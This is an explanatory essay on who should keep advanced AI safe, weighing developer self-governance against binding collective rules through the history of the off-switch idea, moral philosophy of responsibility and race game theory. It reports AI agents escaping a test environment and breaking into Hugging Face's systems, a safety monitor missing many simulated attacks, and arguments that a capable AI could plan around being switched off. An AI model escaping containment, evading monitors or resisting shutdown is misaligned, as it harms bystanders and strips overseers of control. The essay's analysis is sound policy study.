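# Individual responsibility, collective rules and the off switch in the governance of advanced technology

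## What is the disagreement about?

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Supporters of the individual responsibility view think the people who build and run a technology control it, answer for its results, and should govern it by their own judgement. Supporters of the collective rules view think any developer that holds back alone will lose to its competitors, so safety depends on rules that bind all developers. In September 2026 the heads of several of the largest technology companies publicly took opposite sides. Earlier that year, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

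People in this debate often reply that someone can just unplug an AI system if it misbehaves. This claim supports the individual responsibility view, because a builder who can always pull the plug seems to need little outside supervision. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what an AI system physically is.

### What there is to unplug

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train one, developers start with random numbers and run a program that adjusts them little by little, first until the model predicts text well and then until it does well on tasks scored by people or other programs. Training the most capable models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with heavy cooling and a large power supply. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in ordinary files. A trillion weights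 at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the data centre that trained it.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. A computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, takes in a request and computes the reply piece by piece. A developer with many customers runs many copies of a model at once, in several data centres, some of which may belong to other firms. Cutting the power to one machine ends the copies running there, but the weight files remain intact and the same model can start again elsewhere. Removing a model entirely would mean deleting every copy of its weights.

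Many AI systems now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent's mistakes can therefore take effect without a person acting on them, unlike those of a chatbot that only writes text. An agent with internet access and a few passwords can also act on computers that its developer does not own, which made the Hugging Face incident possible.

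Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can keep a model's weights on machines it controls and let customers send requests over the internet. It can also release an open-weight model by publishing the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does, whether through a runaway error or a deliberate escape.

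### Two arguments

The individual responsibility view is easier to assess as a series of steps:

1. People decide which AI systems to build and release, and they can stop the systems they have built.
2. Whoever can stop a thing answers for what it does.
3. Developers who answer for the results will take enough care.
4. So responsible developers are enough, and nobody needs to impose rules on the whole field.

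"Just unplug it" supports the claim that people can stop what they have built. People who use it to argue against regulation also need to show that developers will take enough care, which the remark does not support.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has defended most of this argument. In an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he told developers not to ship what they cannot control and added that companies with unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, bases his case on customer demand instead of legal liability. In a post described in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he wrote that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so developers already have a strong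 incentive to build obedient ones. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

The customer argument works for faults that customers notice and suffer from. It is weaker for the Hugging Face breach, where the victim was a bystander to another company's test. "Don't ship" does not help much there either, since the agents did their damage after escaping from the test, without having been shipped as a product. Huang's answer was that the breach was a failure of containment, and that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". But it is unclear who "we" are. If a laboratory will not close itself, somebody else must have the power to close it, and Huang's position is then no longer purely one of self-government.

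Supporters of the collective rules view can accept that developers control their systems and answer for them. They deny that this produces enough care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several developers compete, and each expects to lose money, customers or influence if it falls behind.
2. A developer that slows down alone bears that loss, while its rivals carry on and most of the danger remains.
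3. So it can happen that every developer wants more caution and none slows down.
4. So only rules that bind all of them will bring the caution about.

This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An off switch does not solve it, because a developer with a switch that works perfectly may still have a strong commercial reason not to use it.

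The best-known recent statement of the worry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. By late September, according to Dina, it had more than 1,300 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

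When Klein raised the letter with Huang, Huang rejected its premise, saying that nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. The two sides therefore disagree about the facts of how much pressure developers are under and whether that pressure helps or harms safety. Zuckerberg thinks that competition rewards safe products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for the leading firms to slow down but does not favour a complete halt.

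In practice the positions overlap. Huang supports outside safety auditors, as do the employees who signed the letter. On 29 September 2026 Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg and other executives signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open making the steps law later. Both camps could sign because the accord postpones the question that divides them, which is what happens when a company decides to stop complying.

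### The unplugging remark since 1951

The idea of cutting a machine's power to control it is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk first broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where humans would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would still feel humbled. He did not examine whether the switch would work. Elsewhere in the talk, he observed that people can give a machine orders without knowing what will follow from them, much as a person can plant a seed without understanding germination. That is some reason to doubt that building a machine brings full control over it.

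Nine years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. He worried that operators would lack the time and information to use the switch, even if the switch worked. If a machine acts on its data faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. He also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

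Wiener had little evidence from real machines. He cited checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them, and nobody would have had trouble switching one off. But his argument applies to any machine that is faster than the people watching it, even if it isn't brilliant, and the bottle factory is not especially fast.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later told a TED conference that people's dependence on a system also makes it hard to switch off, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" The internet has no single switch, and very few people would want to use one. Bostrom also asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch on humanity, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent system could. The comparison holds only if the system has some reason to stay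 on, and whether it does is a separate question from how hard the switch is to reach. IBTimes' *AI expert Nick Bostrom* summarised the talk as a claim that such a system would be impossible to switch off. Bostrom made the milder claim that shutting it off is "not necessarily so easy", and said people should not be confident that they have the matter under control.

In September 2026, when someone raised the danger of AI going rogue, President Trump replied, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," as quoted in Raw Story's *'So striking'* (2026). Trump was offering as reassurance what Turing had granted for the sake of argument. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reads the remark more charitably, as a hint at real work by AI companies on emergency brakes. It also objects that powerful AI systems run across many computers,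 so there is no single plug to pull.

### Three things people mean by stopping AI

Two weeks after the "little gear" remark, Trump said of AI as a whole, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He may have meant "must not" rather than "cannot", since he also promised never to stifle its growth. Even if he meant "cannot", the two remarks are consistent, because a person can believe that someone will always be able to stop a given robot and also that nobody can stop the robot industry.

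People who ask whether "we" can switch AI off may be asking any of these questions:

- Can one developer stop its own system, while it still controls the machines and the weights?
- Can anyone stop a system that has spread, so that copies run on machines in many hands?
- Can anyone stop the whole field from advancing?

The disagreement involves several questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A developer could shut down every copy of its newest model while its rivals went on training theirs. A treaty could halt all training and still leave every open-weight model running.

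The two views also need different answers. The individual responsibility view requires that developers can stop their own systems, and that somebody can deal with the copies if weights have leaked or a developer has published them. It does not require a way to stop the field, because on that view nobody should want one. The collective rules view requires a way to slow the field, since a rule that no one can enforce restrains only scrupulous developers. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who support this view, acknowledged that the world today lacks the technical and governance tools to do this.

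The evidence on whether a developer can stop its own system comes from engineering tests and incident records, which can establish how quickly staff notice trouble, how quickly they can halt a run, and whether the system does anything to prevent the halt. Developers can therefore now measure the difficulty Wiener raised about knowing when to turn the machine off. According to Axios, OpenAI staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must now pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made that judgement after the incident, when it already knew the details. The figures in Anthropic's risk report on its older model Claude Opus 4.6 are less reassuring. The company ran its automated monitor ten times against each of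 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught half of them, and it caught only eight every time.

To stop a system that has spread, it helps to know who holds the weights, what equipment can run them, and whether anyone can find that equipment and shut it down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence, which would let an authority cut off a runaway system's computing power. It added that today's versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips carried the mechanism. If that is right, unplugging even one escaped system could require the kind of common rule that the unplugging remark is supposed to make unnecessary.

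Whether anyone can stop the field is mainly a question about people and institutions, and the evidence is historical and political. It includes what developers did when keeping a promise went against their interests, whether earlier agreements to hold back a technology lasted, and whether inspectors could detect a large training run that someone wanted to hide. It also includes relations between states. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported that Trump told reporters on 10 September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was worried about losing to China. He put the American lead at about a year. A government that thinks this way has the same reason as a company not to slow down alone, and a successful shutdown test on one company's model would not change that.

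## Does control over a technology make its developers responsible for what it does?

The individual responsibility view includes the claim that whoever can stop something is responsible for what it does. Philosophers usually require more before they hold a person responsible for a harm. They ask whether the person had some control over what happened, knew or should have known what was likely to follow, and could have done something else without undue hardship. Accounts of responsibility usually focus on people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), but a developer's actions rarely have such consequences.

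When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, nobody on the staff had picked the individual commands. But the staff had chosen to train the model, give it tools and run the test, and they had chosen how closely to watch it. People blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, even though a sleeping driver controls nothing, because the driver chose to set off tired. By the same reasoning, a developer can be responsible for what an agent does after the developer has lost control of it. Having an off switch, on the other hand, isn't enough, because operators may lack the information to use it in time, as Wiener's did.

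Knowledge is harder to judge, because developers have to decide before they know all the facts. In *What We Together Do*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) imagined rescuers who must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which of two shafts holds ten miners. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. If both shafts are equally likely, the rescuers should close the third gate, which saves nine men where the others save five on average, even though anyone who knew where the men were would choose differently. Parfit concluded that people should decide, and be blamed, according to what they had reason to believe at the time. By this standard, developers are excused for harms they had no reason to expect, but not for harms that result from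 relying on a test environment they had reason to doubt.

Developers nearly always have an alternative, since they can delay a release or run a test on machines with no internet connection. Lost sales are a real cost, but they don't coerce a developer the way a threat of death would. The case is harder when a developer expects to go out of business if it holds back, and expects its rivals to do the dangerous thing anyway.

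It takes less to have a duty to prevent future harm than to deserve blame for past harm. A passer-by next to an emergency stop button ought to press it when a machine catches someone's sleeve, even though the passer-by did nothing to cause the accident. Similarly, a developer can have a duty to fix a fault even if nobody is to blame for it.

Luck matters to blame as well. Parfit described a parent who leaves a baby in the bath, then runs back upstairs feeling that how badly they have acted depends on what they find. He thought this feeling was mistaken, because blame should depend on what people intend and have reason to believe. If he is right, two laboratories that run the same leaky test are equally at fault, even if only one laboratory's agents find the leak. The law treats the two differently, because courts mostly award compensation only after damage has occurred.

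### Can developers steer a technology?

Some writers doubt that developers have much control even over what gets built. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the search for efficient methods grows by its own logic, and that people have little choice but to adopt a more efficient method when they find one. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), thought that people do make decisions about technology but drift into results that nobody chose, and then adjust their aims to suit the systems they have.

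If Ellul's claim were true without exception, developers would have no alternative and would deserve no blame. But regulating them would also be pointless, so his determinism is as much a problem for collective rules as for individual responsibility.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, saw something like Winner's drift in the making of the atomic bomb. He noted that Robert Oppenheimer agreed to lead the project because he feared Hitler might get the bomb, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered. When some physicists felt that perhaps it should stop, Oppenheimer argued for going on, which Joy put down mainly to momentum, since the first test was close. But people who meet to argue about stopping presumably think they can stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had ended his own part in the work by leaving in late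 1944, though he could not stop the project.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a different limit on control, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

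In remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued against Joy that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a final verdict on a whole technology, but it is less help to a developer making a particular decision. People could see that cars needed brakes without knowing whether cars were good on balance. The objection also doesn't justify continuing development, because people who can't foresee the harms can't rule them out.

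Joy illustrated the difficulty of changing course late with a passage warning that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called his actions criminally insane but found some merit in the passage's reasoning. In the scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better, and they lose control without ever deciding to hand it over.

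Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. This returns some responsibility to the developer, because a company that cannot predict what its model will do can still know whether it could withdraw the model. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, but not an open-weight one.

### Many hands and learning machines

A developer is also made up of many people. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. AI systems involve at least as many people, including those who gather the data, train and test the model, own the data centre and write the instructions an agent follows.

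Thompson thought individuals could still be held responsible, and he preferred to ask what each person caused and how willingly each acted. He objected to putting all the responsibility on the person at the top or on the organisation as a whole. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees also argued, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), that philosophers had been too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility. In other work they distinguished a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

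Many AI accidents would probably be fragmented in this sense. Suppose one engineer leaves a hole in a test environment, another silences an alarm that keeps going off, and a manager sets a deadline that leaves no time for a check. Each is responsible for something, though none of them released an agent. Such a company lacks a person whose job is to see how these actions combine, and it can appoint one before anything goes wrong.

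People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of machines that learn cannot, even in principle, predict how those machines will behave, and so cannot be morally responsible or legally liable for what they do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is to blame under the usual ideas of responsibility.

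Today's AI models fit his description well, since nobody writes their behaviour line by line. But the conclusion holds only if responsibility requires very precise prediction. People expect the owner of a large dog to keep it on a lead because they know that dogs bite, even though the owner cannot predict whom it will bite or when. Similarly, a developer whose agents have broken out of one test knows that such escapes are possible. The gap is real when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and it shrinks with each published incident. Even then, the gap applies only to blame, and the developer can still owe the victims an explanation and have a duty to prevent a repetition.

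Jensen Huang advises developers not to ship what they cannot control, which is in effect the option that Matthias dismissed. If control meant predicting everything a model will do, developers could not ship any of their current models. Huang presumably means something looser, such as being able to contain and stop a model. If so, the individual responsibility view depends on how well developers can do those things.

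### The relinquishment dispute of 2000

In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, Joy asked scientists to give up some of their work. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups might one day need only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories, to misuse them. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic answer, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

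Joy wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle even if it harmed them personally. He also wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and extending to commercial laboratories. His favourite precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It shows that a country can hold back first, but it is a much weaker example of a rule that countries obeyed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme.

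In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared most of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, so there is no single project to stop. Giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide" for a person, company or nation, and would drive the work underground to people with fewer scruples.

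Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and replicating machines would have to get copying instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also wanted regulatory oversight. He took encouragement from the record on computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computer networks. He admitted that viruses don't kill people, but expected a far more intense response to anything that did.

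The philosopher Max More was more hostile in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by his Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He said that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people but not dangerous ones, and that open societies should therefore develop these technologies faster, along with defences against them. He added that he might not choose relinquishment even if it did improve humanity's odds of survival, since he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival, a disagreement with Joy that evidence about risk could not settle.

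The three disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Kurzweil's phrase about economic suicide describes the competitive pressure that worries supporters of collective rules. Like them, More believed that restraint by only some developers fails. But he thought a general agreement was impossible, so he saw this failure as a reason to speed up. Much therefore depends on how far agreement is possible, which can differ between technologies, and More offered little evidence beyond the spread of nuclear weapons.

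### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

AI companies have used a version of More's argument to explain why they exist. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined its general form in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, admits it would be better if nobody did the research, and says, correctly, that otherwise someone else will do it. Glover thought this argument was surprisingly difficult to refute, at least for someone who judges acts by their consequences. He noted that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could make the same argument, though most people would dismiss it from them.

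The usual retort, "what if everyone did that?", didn't satisfy him. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a full description of the act has to include the fact that a replacement is waiting. If everyone took such jobs when an equally able person would otherwise take them, little would change.

Glover thought it more promising to look for consequences that the scientist had left out. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the rival for the job might never have done. Refusing on principle may slightly influence colleagues, whose own refusals may influence others, in what Glover called a spiral. If a scientist takes the job and secretly works slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of their life. Glover conceded that these effects do not always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right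 to take the job.

Glover separately considered the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that where a harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, a contribution that doesn't affect the result may count for nothing.

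Both patterns occur in AI. Each company that joins a race incrementally increases the pressure on the others, just as each bandit adds to the loss. Publishing a dangerous open-weight model is more like passing a threshold, because after the first is public, a second of the same kind adds much less danger.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the replaceability argument its best support. In one of his examples, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and five are available. The fifth should go and save ten other people elsewhere, because what matters is the difference one's act makes. But in another example, two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither gunman's shot changes whether the victim dies, yet it is absurd to say that neither does wrong. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to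 a set of acts that together do harm. A developer could not then excuse itself on the grounds that another developer was about to do the same thing.

Parfit withdrew this four years later. In *What We Together Do* he concluded that the gunmen act wrongly together, in the sense that they produce an outcome they could jointly have avoided, but that neither acts wrongly individually. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he intended and had reason to believe. In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Björn Petersson (2004) took a position between these two views. He thought an act's effects can include more than the difference it makes by itself, but denied that belonging to a harmful group is enough to make an act wrong regardless of its causal connection to the harm.

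Parfit's later account still leaves plenty of room for a duty to hold back. Whether a party has that duty depends on what happens if it holds back alone. The table shows how good each outcome is for everyone, not how much the parties profit.

| | If holding back alone costs nothing | If holding back alone does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | Bad | Second-best |
| Only one holds back | Bad | Bad |
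| Both hold back | Best | Best |

If holding back alone does no harm, any chance that the other party will also hold back is reason enough to do it. If it does harm, for instance by leaving development to a more reckless rival, the right choice depends on how likely the other party is to hold back. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if both hold back, 5 if both carry on and 0 if only one holds back. If the other party holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and carrying on is worth 5(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. A credible promise or an enforceable law can therefore change what a developer ought to do by changing what it can expect of its rivals.

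Small probabilities matter too. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If a country's reactors had a thousand parts, each with that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the engineers should expect a catastrophe about every thousand days. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that this kind of risk calculation handles tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's own theory does. This approach suits AI development, because developers rarely know that their work will do harm but may have reason to think it slightly raises the chance of a very large harm. Kai Spiekermann's *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) discusses harms such as those from plastic bags and driving, where millions of people each contribute almost nothing. Frontier AI developers are few, so they can't easily say the same of their own contributions.

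A developer therefore has a good excuse only in fairly narrow circumstances. Someone else must really be about to build the same thing at about the same time, and the developer must take that party's place rather than become one more competitor. The comparison with Glover's scientist is weakest on this second condition, because the AI market has no fixed number of places, unlike a weapons laboratory with one vacancy. A new company that enters because the existing ones are reckless usually leaves them all in business. The developer must also be safer than its rivals in practice, and its refusal must be unlikely to influence anyone. Glover remarked that a refusal by someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and the leading AI companies are closer to Russell's position than to an obscure chemist's.

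Even a developer that meets all these conditions may build the technology only if it keeps to the terms it used to justify doing so. For example, a developer that says it will be more careful than whoever would build it instead has to actually take that extra care.

### The duty to promote rules

Some people think nobody should take part in a wrong, even when refusing changes nothing. Glover named this view after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come to rule the world but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but doubted that they always act rightly, because others may suffer when they refuse to take part. A person who can't prevent a harm by refusing might do more good by getting everyone to stop causing it.

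Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people who have done the best they could individually may still have failed in their duty if they belonged to a group that could have done better together and they could have persuaded it to. He also saw that establishing a rule takes effort and that everyone benefits from the rule whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. He concluded that some people must be willing to do their share without a selfish reason to get the rule established, after which it may sustain itself.

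The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a similar view about climate change in 2005. He could find no sound principle that made it wrong to drive a car that uses a lot of petrol for fun on a Sunday, since one drive causes no identifiable harm. He thought people should press their governments to act instead. Critics have replied that one drive may do a little expected harm, and that if it is too small to matter, one voter's letter to a politician probably is too. The objection about the letter is much weaker when applied to the head of a frontier developer, whose opinions on regulation reach presidents.

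Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, gave a broader account in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Using sweatshops as one example, she argued that people who contribute to an unjust system through normal, lawful behaviour share a responsibility to act together to change it, but don't deserve blame for it. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if someone has a duty to help change things and does nothing year after year, the neglect is itself a past wrong, and blame seems appropriate.

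The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did roughly what Parfit and Young recommend, by asking for the means of a joint slowdown while their companies were still racing. Signing doesn't excuse careless work in the meantime. A duty to promote rules also doesn't require supporting every rule, since a large company may favour one mainly because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

A developer can accept personal responsibility and consistently conclude that it should therefore seek rules that bind everyone, including itself. A developer's claim that competition leaves it no choice is harder to defend if it also lobbies against workable rules that would ease that competition, because it is then helping to maintain the pressure it uses as an excuse.

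## If every developer wants to be careful, why might none slow down?

A developer that blames competition for its lack of caution is making a claim about its payoffs, or how well it would do under each combination of its own and its rivals' choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check that claim. In the simplest case, two developers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves or race. Fairly small changes in the payoffs determine whether they need a binding rule, a little trust, or neither.

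### A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners who each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

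A does better by racing here, however much it trusts B. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraining is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth exactly 1 more for every value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

The assurance game changes two of the numbers. Each developer now gets 4 from joint restraint, and a developer that races alone gets 3, perhaps because it would suffer too if its system caused a disaster.

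| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, restraining is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Two developers with these payoffs will both be careful without anyone forcing them if they trust each other enough, but will otherwise both race, even though they dislike the result. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

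A penalty can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a regulator takes 1.5 from any developer that races. Racing alone then yields 2.5 and joint racing yields 0.5, so restraint is better by 0.5 whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore restrain themselves, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every racer, but it would have to be above 2 if the regulator caught only half of them.

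In the prisoner's dilemma, if the penalty binds only A, then A restrains and B races. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and B's rises from 2 to 4, which is what companies fear from a national law that foreign rivals can ignore. In the assurance game, the same one-sided penalty leads both to restrain. A restrains because the penalty makes racing worse for it than restraining, and B, seeing this, restrains too because it gets 4 rather than the 3 it would get from racing alone. The common claim that a rule must bind everyone to be useful therefore holds in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game.

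Repetition can also change the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer will hold back until the other races, and will then race in every later round. A developer that races first earns 4 in that round and 2 in each round after it, while mutual restraint earns each developer 3 per round. Restraint earns at least as much on average if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another. This requires each developer to notice when the other has started racing, and the lead from a single round must not settle the contest.

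### Five things that make restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each factor corresponds to a quantity in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | Raises *p* |
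| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | Raises the 3 |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | Raises the 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | Lowers the 4 |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worse | Lowers the 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not make restraint the better choice. But if a lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, restraint becomes better for any developer who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will also show restraint. A policy could therefore succeed without making racing unprofitable in every case, as long as it made racing alone less attractive and gave the developers some reason to trust each other.

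Shared downside is a less dependable reason to cooperate. If both developers got 0 when they raced, a developer that expected its rival to race would rather give way and get 1. But the more confident A was that B would give way, the more A would want to race. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Askell and colleagues noted that more trust can reduce cooperation in games of this kind, and left such games out of their analysis.

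Their analysis assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledged may be false, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they found implausible, in order to study a pessimistic case. They thought AI development would probably involve many rounds, which helps cooperation, but a sudden leap in capability could make it more like a game played once.

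### Racing to the precipice

Both of the small games have only two players, with equal skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams of differing skill, each trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

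A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain from the cut is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

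Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
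| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

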